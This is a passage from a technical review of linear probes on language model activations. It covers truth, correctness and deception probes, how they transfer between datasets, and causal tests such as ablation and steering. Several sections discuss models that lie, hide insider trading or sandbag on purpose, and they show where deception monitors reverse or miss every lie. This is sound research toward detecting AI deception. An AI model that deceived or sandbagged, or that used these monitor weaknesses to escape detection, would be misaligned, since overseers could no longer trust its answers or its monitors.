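Leaving a dataset out of the pool is more informative. In the example, a probe calibrated on six tasks would be at chance on the seventh, whereas a shared direction would carry over. Azizian and colleagues ran this test, and performance dropped substantially on every task. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, had more success with six sets of lies and honest answers for Llama-3.3-70B, five of them from a benchmark called Liars' Bench. Probes calibrated on one set averaged 0.732 on the others, and probes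 calibrated on five sets averaged 0.850 on the sixth. This gain indicates that the sets have something in common, although the larger number of examples may account for part of it. Both averages are well below the matched average of 0.983.

Ying and colleagues also looked for directions shared by all domains and directions specific to one. They fitted a probe to all domains, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another probe to what was left, and so on. The first probe was 85 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the domain. After they removed five directions shared by all domains and nine shared by only some, probes fitted to a single domain still worked well on that domain but were near chance on the others.

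In another experiment, the researchers removed whatever predicted truth in one domain and refitted the probes on the others. The refitted probes scored as well as before when trained and tested on the same domain, but they transferred to some domains and not to others. This suggests that some directions predict truth in only a few domains.

A narrow direction, one that predicts the label in only one dataset, might represent a special kind of truth or just wording that differs between that dataset's true and false statements. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated statements may contain such cues. Measuring how well wording alone predicts the label in each domain, as Garg did for Marks and Tegmark's datasets, would help distinguish the two explanations.

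Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, accounts for part of the gap between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods. In a separate comparison, apparently without the ethical statements, truth probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the post-trained versions. Transfer scores therefore depend on the version of the model as well as on the pair of datasets.

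### Can the angle between two probes predict transfer?

An ordinary cosine counts every activation equally, even ones that hardly vary. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations, with 8,192 numbers at each position, vary appreciably in fewer than 100 dimensions. They therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the target activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

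Here w_A is the probe calibrated on the source and w_B the one calibrated on the target. Suppose w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), and the two activations are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.0001. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the probes look almost opposed. The weighted cosine is 0.998, because the second activation varies so little that it barely affects either probe's scores. In Ying and colleagues' transfer table, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variance in AUROC, against 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

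Ying and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why the fit is so close, but much of the explanation is in the formula. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the target data, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The weighted cosine is therefore the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the refitted probe's scores. If the refitted probe is nearly perfect, its scores are close to a copy of the labels. More exactly, if it is the best linear predictor of the labels,

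cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = r_A / r_B

where r_A and r_B are the correlations of each probe's scores with the labels.

The correlation r_A is itself a measure of how well the transferred probe does. If the classes are equally common and their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(√2 r / √(1 − r²))

| Correlation with the labels | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 |
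| 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 |

Each step of 0.2 raises AUROC by 0.11 to 0.13, so the relationship is almost linear over this range. One should expect this when the refitted probes are nearly perfect, as they were in this study.

In Al Zami and colleagues' own transfer table, the weighted cosine explained 82 per cent of the variance, the ordinary cosine explained 19 per cent, and the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels explained 93 per cent. This is a side result, and the full report on it is available only on request, but it agrees with the algebra. In a preregistered test on directions built from different groups of questions, the weighted cosine again did better than the ordinary one, but by a smaller margin, 67 per cent to 41 per cent.

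Neither statistic can predict transfer to an unlabeled dataset, because the weighted cosine requires a probe calibrated on the target dataset and the simpler correlation requires the target labels. Anyone with those labels can calculate the transfer AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is more useful for correcting the argument from geometry, since it shows that two probes with a low ordinary cosine may still rank the same examples in nearly the same order.

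### Correctness probes on three small models

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows that models can behave differently under the same test. The probes use the activations at the end of a question, before the model starts its reply, to predict whether the answer will be correct. Kazei calibrated them on each of three question sets (ConfabQA, PopQA and TriviaQA) and measured them on all three. The margin is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common label in the measurement set, in percentage points.

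| Model | Average matched margin | Average transfer margin | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 | 81% |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 | −54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 | −14% |

Gemma has a clearly larger matched margin than Qwen but a worse transfer margin, so the two scores rank these models in opposite orders. (Kazei's text calls Gemma's matched margin the largest of the three, but by these figures Llama's is.)

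Gemma's negative average comes from two of its six transfers, both with PopQA as the target. Probes calibrated on ConfabQA and TriviaQA were 38.3 and 46.8 per cent accurate there, although labelling every answer incorrect would have scored 80.2 per cent. The other four transfers beat the majority guess by an average of 8.3 points. Kazei kept the source dataset's activation standardisation and threshold, so an offset between datasets could have made the probes label too many answers correct even if they still ranked the answers well. Accuracy alone does not show whether this happened or the probes ranked the answers poorly.

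Llama's 81 per cent also needs careful interpretation. Two of its transfers to ConfabQA were about 94 per cent accurate, slightly better than the probe calibrated on ConfabQA itself. But a classifier given only features of the question, including its expected difficulty, reached 91.8 per cent when calibrated on ConfabQA. Llama also declined to answer 62.9 per cent of the PopQA questions, and these refusals were labelled incorrect, so part of what transfers may be a signal that the model is about to refuse. Kazei found that about 83 per cent of the matched margin over question features remained when the refusals were excluded, but did not repeat this check for the transfers.

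### Deception probes on small and large models

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. An informal follow-up used three of Apollo's datasets on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In these datasets, the model may lie while playing a character, hide insider trading, or deliberately do badly on multiple-choice questions (sandbagging). The follow-up calibrated a logistic regression on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other two.

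Each model's matched AUROC, averaged over the datasets, was between 0.88 and 0.91. The 30 transfers averaged 0.468. Probes calibrated on roleplaying were reversed on sandbagging in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.273 for Gemma-2-9B. Without these five results, the transfer average is 0.52. Flipping their scores would give AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84, but nobody would know to do so without labelled sandbagging examples.

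The author notes that the test neither replicates Apollo's results on the 70B model nor contradicts them. The 70B model wrote all the responses and the small models only read them, so "deceptive" describes what the 70B model did. A 1B model need not represent that text as its own lie. The response formats also differed, with free-form dialogue for roleplaying and multiple-choice answers for sandbagging. Matched AUROCs on sandbagging were between 0.99 and 1.00 even for the smallest model, which suggests a simple cue in the text. The roleplaying probe on Llama-3.1-8B also narrowly failed a check set in advance, scoring 0.9365 when 0.94 was required.

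Small models and borrowed text cannot be the whole explanation for poor transfer, because Al Zami and colleagues found a large drop on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters reading their own responses. On Llama-3.3-70B, 6 of the 30 transfers were below chance. They also found that moving a probe to another layer can change which transfers fail. Two probes on this model used the same recipe and the same calibration data, pairs of statements produced under instructions to be honest or deceptive:

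| Measured on | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading another model of a falsehood | 1.00 | 0.972 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.675 |
| Denying knowledge of hazardous answers | 0.12 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.338 |
| Lying on instruction | 0.95 | 0.971 |

The layer-20 results might suggest that the probe detects lies about insider trading but reverses on lies about knowledge, while the layer-40 results might suggest the opposite. Even a score of 0.936 does not make the probe a usable detector. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of answers to ordinary instructions, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies in the third row.

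### Which explanations the tables can separate

The sandbagging results rule out some explanations for the reversal. The activations contained the necessary information, because probes calibrated on sandbagging were almost perfect on that dataset. An offset in the activations cannot explain the reversal, because it would not change AUROC within a dataset. The standard errors, between 0.012 and 0.016, are too small for the chance selection of test dialogues to explain it.

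The results do not show what reversed. A probe may have learned a style of writing that goes with deception in dialogue and with honesty in multiple-choice answers, or it may have tracked a real signal that the calibration labels did not separate from deception (aliasing). Each dataset also had fewer dialogues than any of the models had activations, so many directions could fit the calibration examples equally well. The transfer table does not include the pooled scores, which would show whether one readout could work for both datasets.

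Even a random direction can have an AUROC far from 0.5, so such a score does not show that a direction has a meaningful connection to the label. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on the lies about knowledge in Llama-3.3-70B at layer 40. The middle 95 per cent of the AUROCs extended up to 0.926, and must have extended down to about 0.07, because reversing a random direction gives another random direction. This can happen when a few strong features of the text, such as whether a reply is a denial, dominate the activations and also correlate with the label. A bootstrap over test examples misses this variation because it keeps the direction fixed. The agreement among five small models is limited reassurance, since they were all given the same text.

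Comparing lies and honest answers with the same wording removes some of these cues. In 125 of the 139 lies about knowledge, the model said it did not know an answer it had been shown to know. Classifying replies only by whether they denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916, slightly below the layer-40 probe's 0.936. Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The probe still scored 0.779, above the random directions' upper limit of 0.733. But those replies answered different questions, so the score could reflect the topic of the question rather than whether the model knew the answer.

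### Features other than raw activations

A probe with thousands of weights can easily rely on cues specific to its training dataset. One remedy is to limit the probe to a few features chosen in advance. Al Zami and colleagues, building on an earlier proposal, obtained these features from role-play. A model answers questions as several deceptive and several honest characters, such as a spin doctor and a whistleblower. Subtracting the honest characters' average activations from the deceptive characters' gives a "persona direction" without using any labelled lies from the test datasets.

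The researchers tested the persona direction alone, as well as probes fitted to three numbers that summarise how the characters differ. They also added ten characters, some of whom deny knowing things they do know. The table gives the average transfer AUROC at each model's middle layer.

| What the probe reads | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Mistral-Small-24B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
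| Raw activations | 0.732 | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Three features, original characters | 0.639 | 0.476 | 0.760 | 0.863 |
| Three features, with added characters | 0.866 | 0.539 | 0.704 | 0.874 |
| Persona direction, with added characters | 0.916 | 0.453 | 0.810 | 0.921 |

In the last row, calibration sets only the sign and scale of a fixed direction, so there is little room to overfit. The sign can still be wrong, because if the direction scores below 0.5 on the calibration set, the fitted probe reverses it on every other dataset too.

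The persona direction transferred better than the raw probe on three of the four models. It transferred worse on Qwen, even in a second attempt in which Qwen stayed in character much more often. The advantage also depended on the layer, appearing at all 16 layers tested on Llama but at only nine on Mistral, seven on Gemma and six on Qwen.

The comparison also does not show that persona features are better than labelled lies. Al Zami and colleagues added the ten characters after seeing the original direction fail on lies about knowledge, so that dataset was not a blind test. Without that dataset, a probe calibrated on all the other datasets together nearly matched the persona direction on Llama, at 0.915 against 0.917. More varied calibration data therefore helped transfer about as much here as restricting the features. In the test on small models, a simpler restriction on which activations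 the probe could use left transfer near chance, with averages from 0.453 to 0.489.

### Controlling for answer length

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and their responses tend to be longer when the answer is wrong. *U-Space* measures how much this difference in length helps scores meant to detect uncertainty. Across three models and four benchmarks, counting the tokens in a response gave an AUROC of 0.686 for telling wrong answers from right ones. Feature-Gaps, a supervised method that fits directions to the activations, gave 0.688.

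To control for length, the study sorts the responses into ten groups of similar length, calculates the AUROC within each group, and averages the results. The AUROC for length alone then falls to 0.524, which is still slightly above 0.5 because responses within a group differ a little in length. The AUROC for Feature-Gaps falls to 0.633. The study's own score falls only from 0.711 to 0.693. This score uses no correctness labels and combines the spread of the model's predictions with how far its activations point towards words of doubt.

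More than a quarter of the supervised method's advantage over chance disappears when the answers have similar lengths, so its 0.688 is poor evidence that its directions represent uncertainty. The drop does not make the original figures wrong, and a practical error detector could still use answer length if long answers really are less reliable.

Length is a particular problem for transfer tests because it can correlate with errors in mathematics, science and general knowledge alike. A probe that had learned only length could score well above chance in every cell of a transfer table. Lu addressed this possibility by adjusting for length in the transfers between mathematics and films. Applying the same ten-group comparison to every column of a table would address it more generally.

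## Does a good score show that the model knows or uses the information?

Suppose that a truth probe beats the wording-only floor and transfers to other datasets, even among answers of similar length. A researcher might conclude that the model knows which statements are true. That could mean any of four things:

| Claim | Score that bears on it | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The label can be extracted | Matched score | A floor from simple inputs |
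| Training put it there in that form | None alone | The same probe on an untrained network, and the label's share of the variance |
| The model holds it in one format across contexts | Transfer and pooled scores | New contexts in which rival labels disagree |
| The model acts on it | None | Changing the activations and observing the output |

The claims are ordered roughly from weaker to stronger, but the fourth can be true even if the third is false, because a model can use information that it stores differently in each context.

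*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, grades claims in a similar way. Its lowest grade, weak decodability, corresponds to a good matched score. Its highest grade is steerability, which even strong decodability does not establish. The researchers test steerability by shifting the activations until the probe outputs a different value, then comparing the model's actions with those it would take if that value were correct.

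### Should "know" cover information that the model does not use?

One argument for using "know" of any extractable information is that people who keep secrets know things they never say, so behaviour in a single situation is a poor test of knowledge. Similarly, a model that gives every rival the wrong value in Jayabahu's game needs the right value to do so. The broad usage also suits people who build monitors, since a deception detector needs only a readable signal, whether or not the model uses it. Mavani and colleagues adopt this usage and define it explicitly.

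The argument against this broad usage is that extractable information is too common. An encyclopedia is full of it, and probes can read parts of speech from a layer with random weights. The broad usage also blurs the practical difference between lacking information and failing to act on it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work on tool-calling agents in which a probe had an AUROC of 0.99 but the agents still failed to act. Their failure probably needs a different remedy than the failure of an agent that lacks the information.

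The secret-keeper example does not settle the question, because someone keeping a secret still acts on it by avoiding certain topics, and might tell a trusted friend. One could therefore say that a model knows something only if the information guides its behaviour in at least some circumstances. This is closer to ordinary usage, but it makes it hard to show that a model doesn't know something, since a model that ignores the information in one task may use it in another.

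### Decoding a variable and accounting for the activations

Comparing probe scores on a trained and an untrained network tests whether training put the information in the activations, but it does not show what form the information takes. A probe can decode a variable perfectly even if that variable accounts for very little of the variation in the activations.

Take three unrelated activations, the first of which equals a variable z with a variance of 1. The other two have variances of 4 and 5. A linear probe predicts z perfectly by reading the first activation. In the other direction, z predicts only 1 of the 10 units of variance in the activations, so the reverse R-squared is 0.1. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* defines this quantity as

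R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E[f(x)]‖²

where f(x) is the vector of activations, z holds the variables that generated the input, and W and μ give the best linear prediction of the activations from z. The paper calls a network a "linear world model" of z if its activations equal Wz + μ plus a small remainder that is uncorrelated with z. Such a network has a reverse R-squared close to 1.

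Ordinary probe scores cannot identify a linear world model, because a linear probe can also read almost any smooth variable accurately from a sufficiently wide network with random weights. In a simulation with two variables, probes on an untrained network came close to an R-squared of 1 with about 100 activations. With 1,024 activations, the untrained network's reverse R-squared was about 0.2. Trained networks of the same size had a forward R-squared of 1.000 with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but their reverse R-squared was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it. This is probably because reading a variable from a direction that hardly varies takes a large readout weight. The penalty discourages such weights, so the variable ends up accounting for more of the variance in the activations.

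The paper proposes three diagnostics. The first is how close the reverse R-squared comes to its ceiling. If z has r independent dimensions, its reverse R-squared cannot exceed the share of the activations' variance that lies in the r leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. In the example with three activations, the ceiling is 0.5 and z's reverse R-squared is a fifth of that. The second diagnostic is whether the variance that z explains lies in those leading components. The third is transfer to another condition. These diagnostics can rule out a linear world model if the scores are low, but they cannot establish one.

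The researchers applied these to a real network, the image encoder DINOv3-B/16. They drew scenes of people and animals in two visual styles, with the same set of possible positions in both. They then used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict 12 position coordinates from the encoder's activations.

| | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared, positions from activations | 0.88 | 0.33 |
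| R-squared, activations from positions | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Correlation, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

(The first two rows use the encoder's summary vector, and the other two use an average over image patches.)

The untrained network's score of 0.33 is partly due to the choice of penalty, and it rises to 0.66 when cross-validation sets the penalty. The reverse scores differ more. In one of the two styles, the pretrained encoder reached 35 per cent of its ceiling and the untrained one reached 5 per cent. The pretrained encoder's first 17 components also covered 90 per cent of the variance that positions could predict, while untrained encoders needed 55 to 59. Pretraining therefore changed the form in which positions are available, although positions still explain less than half of the variance.

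The transfer test bears on the third claim. The researchers centred the activations of each style on their own mean so that a simple offset between styles could not affect the result. They emphasise that the pretrained encoder's lead over the untrained one was as large in the new style (0.42) as in the old (0.41), and conclude that the contribution of pretraining does not depend on style. That conclusion depends on measuring the lead in correlations. Squaring the average correlations gives a lead of roughly 0.57 in the old style and 0.37 in the new, so the lead in explained variance shrinks by about a third. The result is better evidence for a format partly shared between styles than for one that is independent of style.

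A network may have learned a variable even if that variable accounts for only a small share of the variance. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, the forward R-squared rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse R-squared fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The network may also use the variable, since later layers can amplify a weak signal.

### Information that the task does not need

Training can also leave a network with readable information that its task never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then fitted probes to predict the tense of ordinary sentences.

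In one type of network, these probes were 82.8 per cent accurate, compared with 82.9 per cent when the network was trained on an equal number of unrestricted pairs. The results were also close for whether the subject was singular or plural (78.8 and 79.5 per cent) and for whether the object was (75.5 and 76.1 per cent). The restriction was imperfect because a program assigned the tenses, and its labels matched the standard ones only 89 per cent of the time. But if the network had kept information about tense because it helped with the task, removing nearly all of that benefit should have lowered the score noticeably.

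Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings and trained on the full task, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, where chance is 50. Anyone who claims that training put the information there therefore needs to specify whether they mean pretraining the embeddings or training on the task. In a separate synthetic test, probes recovered properties from the networks well above chance even when those properties were random noise with respect to the task.

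### Removing the information

No probe score can directly test the fourth claim, because scoring a probe doesn't change the network's computation. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that a readable signal may be a by-product with no effect on the output. Finding out whether the signal has an effect requires intervening on the network's computation.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model uses a property, removing it should damage the model's performance. They removed a property from BERT's activations by repeatedly fitting a linear classifier to predict it and deleting the classifier's directions, as Ying and colleagues later did. When no such classifier did more than one point better than guessing the most common label, they ran BERT's word-prediction layer on the remaining activations. As a control, they removed the same number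 of random directions.

The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
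| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing broad parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. Probes also predicted phrase boundaries well, scoring about 25 points above the majority guess, but removing phrase boundaries did not lower performance. The first row is weak evidence, because BERT has only 768 dimensions here and removing 738 random ones lowered performance almost as much. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the drop in performance, although six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

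The removal may also have taken out information other than the named property. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back and retrained the final step. Accuracy returned to 97 per cent for broad parts of speech but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

Even a clear result applies only to the layer and task tested, and earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. In a version of the test that hid the words BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3. BERT may therefore use phrase ends slightly when the words are hidden.

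If a model behaves the same after a probe's direction is removed, this suggests that the model doesn't use the information only if the removal erased that information. Jayabahu removed the mixed probe's direction from the reward-trained Gemma and saw no change in behaviour, but a new probe could still recover the secret bit perfectly. Removing two, four or eight directions at layer 32 with Elazar's procedure left new probes with an AUROC of about 0.6, still slightly above the range expected from shuffled labels. Jayabahu therefore draws no conclusion from the unchanged behaviour about whether the model uses the bit.

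### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations instead of removing the direction. Jayabahu steered the instructed Gemma at layer 32 with the directions of the ally-fitted and mixed truth probes, and measured how often the model told a rival the truth when the secret bit was 1. Without steering, it did so on 41.9 per cent of these trials.

Across the range of doses, the ally-fitted direction moved this rate from 0.167 to 0.929, while the mixed direction moved it only from 0.365 to 0.524. The ally-fitted direction therefore influenced behaviour much more, even though it had failed as a truth probe. The two directions had similar effects at layers 8 and 16, where they are nearly identical. Neither had much effect at layer 40, although their cosine similarity there was the lowest of the five layers tested.

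These results do not show that the model treats either direction as truth. Jayabahu added the same amount on every trial, so a bias towards answering 1 would raise truthfulness when the bit is 1 and lower it when the bit is 0. When the bit was 0, the model already lied to rivals every time, so its truthfulness could not fall. In the version where the model has to infer the bit, both rates could change, and adding the ally-fitted direction raised one and lowered the other, as a bias towards one answer would.

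In a related experiment, replacing the entire activation vector flipped the answer every time. The model must therefore use something at that position, but the replacement changes the truth, the role and the answer together, so the result doesn't show which of them the model uses.

Ying and colleagues found a similar contrast between general and domain-specific truth directions. They steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93. They were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, where the model was most confident in the correct answer before steering. Steering did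 not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

### Why transfer and causal effect can part

In the toy model of Jayabahu's game, where the prescribed answer (x₂) is three times as strong as the truth (x₁), a direction can give a good readout without influencing the output. Suppose the network has already used the truth to compute its answer, so the later layers use only x₂. If their output is v · h, with v = (0, 1), then adding α times a unit vector d to h changes the output by α(v · d).

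| Probe | Direction d | AUROC for truth on rival trials | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally-fitted | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.0002 | 0.95α |
| Mixed | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0 |

A transfer score depends on how d relates to the label in the two datasets. The steering effect depends on v, which describes how later layers use the activations. Neither the calibration data nor the test data contains v. In this example, the network used the truth, but at an earlier layer. Jayabahu's results are consistent with this account but don't confirm it, and the real mixed direction did have some effect.

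Ying and colleagues suggest another reason, that a general direction may be a mixture of specific ones and only the specific ones affect the output. In the earlier example of seven tasks with perpendicular directions, a step of length 1 along their sum moves the activations by only 1/√7, or about 0.38, along each task's direction. This would explain a weaker effect but not a harmful one. Ying and colleagues attribute the harm to sycophancy, which the general direction also covers. The direction specific to sycophantic lies did even more damage on these questions. The test also favoured directions from factual datasets because all of its questions were factual.

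The best layer for probing can differ from the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) tested this in models that take several kinds of input, such as text and images. Probes read the signal best where it had fully formed, but steering generally worked best earlier, when later layers could still change the outcome. The paper's formula located the best steering layer to within one layer in two models but failed for a third, MiniCPM, where steering peaked late.

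Probes and interventions can also work best at the same layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on all the activations of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, was perfectly accurate at each of 32 layers, so its accuracy doesn't show where the information matters. Interventions along one axis had their largest effect at layer 5, where a probe that read only the position along that axis was also perfectly accurate.

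Even at a single layer, the probe's weights don't reliably show what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe down into features from a sparse autoencoder. Removing features chosen partly for how they activate flipped the model's behaviour 17.6 per cent of the time, about three times as often as removing the features that aligned best with the probe's weights. One likely reason is that a feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active. A confident probe also doesn't mean that steering will work. In the medical tests of *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, the probe's confidence in a case had almost no correlation (−0.002) with the effect of steering on it.

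### From supplied markers to stored facts

Researchers can also test whether a causal effect transfers. In *From Parameters to Answers* (September 2026), Wei, Fang and colleagues did this with questions about countries and continents. They first studied single questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" For each pair of countries, they took the difference between the activations for the two questions after removing fitted components for the continents and for choosing between two records. They used what remained as a request direction.

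On two new wordings, this direction identified the right country for every question at all 36 layers of Qwen-2.5-3B. But at layers 28 to 36 only, deleting or reversing the component along it harmed the answers detectably more than random changes of the same size. At layer 32, deletion left all 96 answers correct, though by a smaller margin. Reversal changed 15 answers, and swapping the whole activation vector changed all 96. Deletion tests whether the model can answer correctly without the component, while reversal tests whether the model's output changes when the component points to another country.

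The transfer test used a second direction, calibrated on prompts that supply the answers. A prompt might state that Kenya has the marker "dax" and China has "fep", then ask for the marker of the first or the second record. Wei and colleagues subtracted the average activations for second-record requests from those for first-record requests. They then deleted the resulting direction while the model answered questions such as "Which continent is the first country in?" The prompt lists Kenya and China but not their continents, so the model has to answer from facts stored in its weights.

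Wei and colleagues tested three models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) with three kinds of answer: continent names, adjectives such as "African", and arbitrary codes defined in the prompt. The effect was stable only for Qwen's adjective answers, at layers 28 to 30 and 32. The largest average effect was 0.11, in units of log probability per token. This is weak evidence that the models choose between supplied answers and stored facts in the same way in both tasks, but it is not good evidence that they choose differently. Before the test, the researchers had removed any overlap between the marker direction and the continent task's own direction for first and second requests, which may have removed the part that the two tasks share.

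A direction for the fact itself transferred more easily. Wei and colleagues calculated the change from "Africa" to "Asia" using only questions answered with continent names, then added it while the model was answering with adjectives. In all three models, this shifted the answer from "African" towards "Asian" by more than any random change of the same size. When the answers were codes, the method worked for only one of the 11 sets that the models could use correctly without intervention.

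## Which splits should a study use for which claim?

Five claims are common, and the claim determines which of the four scores a study needs. A split that supports one claim can be useless for another.

| Claim | Scores needed | Comparison that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present in these data | Matched score on these data, next to a floor | A low transfer score, taken as absence |
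| A change removed the information | Matched score before the change, refitted score after it, and a floor for each | Matched score before against transfer score after |
| Two kinds of data share one format | Transfer in both directions, both refitted scores, the pooled score, and ideally a third dataset outside the pool | Two high matched scores from two different probes |
| A detector will work on unseen data | Transfer scores on several datasets that influenced no choice, at the threshold the detector will use | A matched or pooled score |
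| Two models differ | A fresh probe on each model, with the same inputs and labels; for format, also one model's probe applied to the other | Matched scores on different inputs |

A high transfer score is also enough to support the first claim, so refitting the probe matters most when transfer fails. A claim that information was lost also needs a rough estimate of the highest score a probe could reach.

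### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose a company has calibrated a probe on chat messages to detect requests for help with fraud. It now wants to use the probe on emails, and it has just updated the model. All the AUROCs below are invented. Assume that every probe was calibrated on the same number of examples and that the 95 per cent intervals extend at most 0.03 to either side.

| Model and data | Wording alone | Fresh probe | Chat probe, unchanged | Probe for chats and emails |
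|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, chats | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Original model, emails | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Original model, call transcripts | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Updated model, chats | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.55 | Not measured |

On emails, the fresh probe scores far above the wording-only classifier, so the activations make fraud easier to detect than simple word cues do. A reader who saw only the chat probe's score of 0.61, which is below the floor, might have concluded that the model barely represents fraud in emails. In the three-part breakdown, 0.30 of the 0.33 drop from chats to emails occurs because calibration on chats picked the wrong readout.

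To find out whether the update removed the information, the company should compare 0.94 with 0.93. That comparison shows no detectable loss. Comparing 0.94 with 0.55 would suggest that the update erased nearly all of it, when the company only needs a new probe.

The pooled probe scores within 0.01 of the fresh probes on both chats and emails, so one readout can work for both. That readout could still be the sum of two unrelated directions. On transcripts, which neither probe was trained on, the pooled probe scores 0.80 and the chat probe 0.74. This suggests a common signal but does not prove one, because transcripts may resemble emails.

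The company's best estimate of the pooled probe's AUROC on a new kind of text is 0.80, based on one dataset. If the company chooses the pooled probe because it did better on transcripts, that estimate is slightly optimistic, and an unbiased one requires a fourth dataset.

The fresh probes scored 0.94 and 0.93 on the same chats, which gives no evidence that the two versions of the model differ in how much a linear probe can extract. The old probe's score of 0.55 shows that it no longer fits. An offset alone cannot explain that score, because adding the same constant to every probe output leaves the AUROC unchanged.

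### How target labels leak in through tuning

Calibration includes every choice that depends on labels. If a researcher uses target labels to choose the layer, threshold, sign or scaling, the transfer test becomes partly matched.

The data used to choose a probe's layer can change how robust the probe appears. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* used a language model to rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical shorthand and casual internet language. The study calibrated probes on the textbook versions for four language models. Choosing the layer with the best test AUROC for each register gave an average AUROC drop of 0.095 from textbook to the other registers. Choosing the layer using textbook examples alone gave a drop of 0.160.

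How the layer is chosen affects one of the study's main conclusions. AUROC fell by 0.21 when the textbook probes were tested on MedMCQA, another set of exam questions, and the study describes this as roughly twice the register drop. But the MedMCQA test used the layer chosen on textbook examples. With the layer chosen the same way, the register drop is 0.160, which is about three-quarters of the MedMCQA drop and larger than the 0.12 drop on a third exam set, MMLU-medical.

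Reusing facts had a similar effect. When the test on other registers included rewordings of facts from the calibration set, the drop shrank from 0.095 to 0.053.

Choosing the layer with the best test score can also make a probe appear to detect a signal when there is none. Suppose the probes on 16 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.5, and the test set has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.57 on average. Neighbouring layers share much of their error, so the real bias is smaller.

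Choosing a probe's sign takes only one bit of information from the target labels, but it can change the probe's AUROC a lot. In Al Zami and colleagues' test on lies about knowledge, the middle 95 per cent of random directions had AUROCs between about 0.07 and 0.93. If those AUROCs followed a normal distribution, flipping every direction that scored below 0.5 would raise the average to about 0.67, even though the directions are random.

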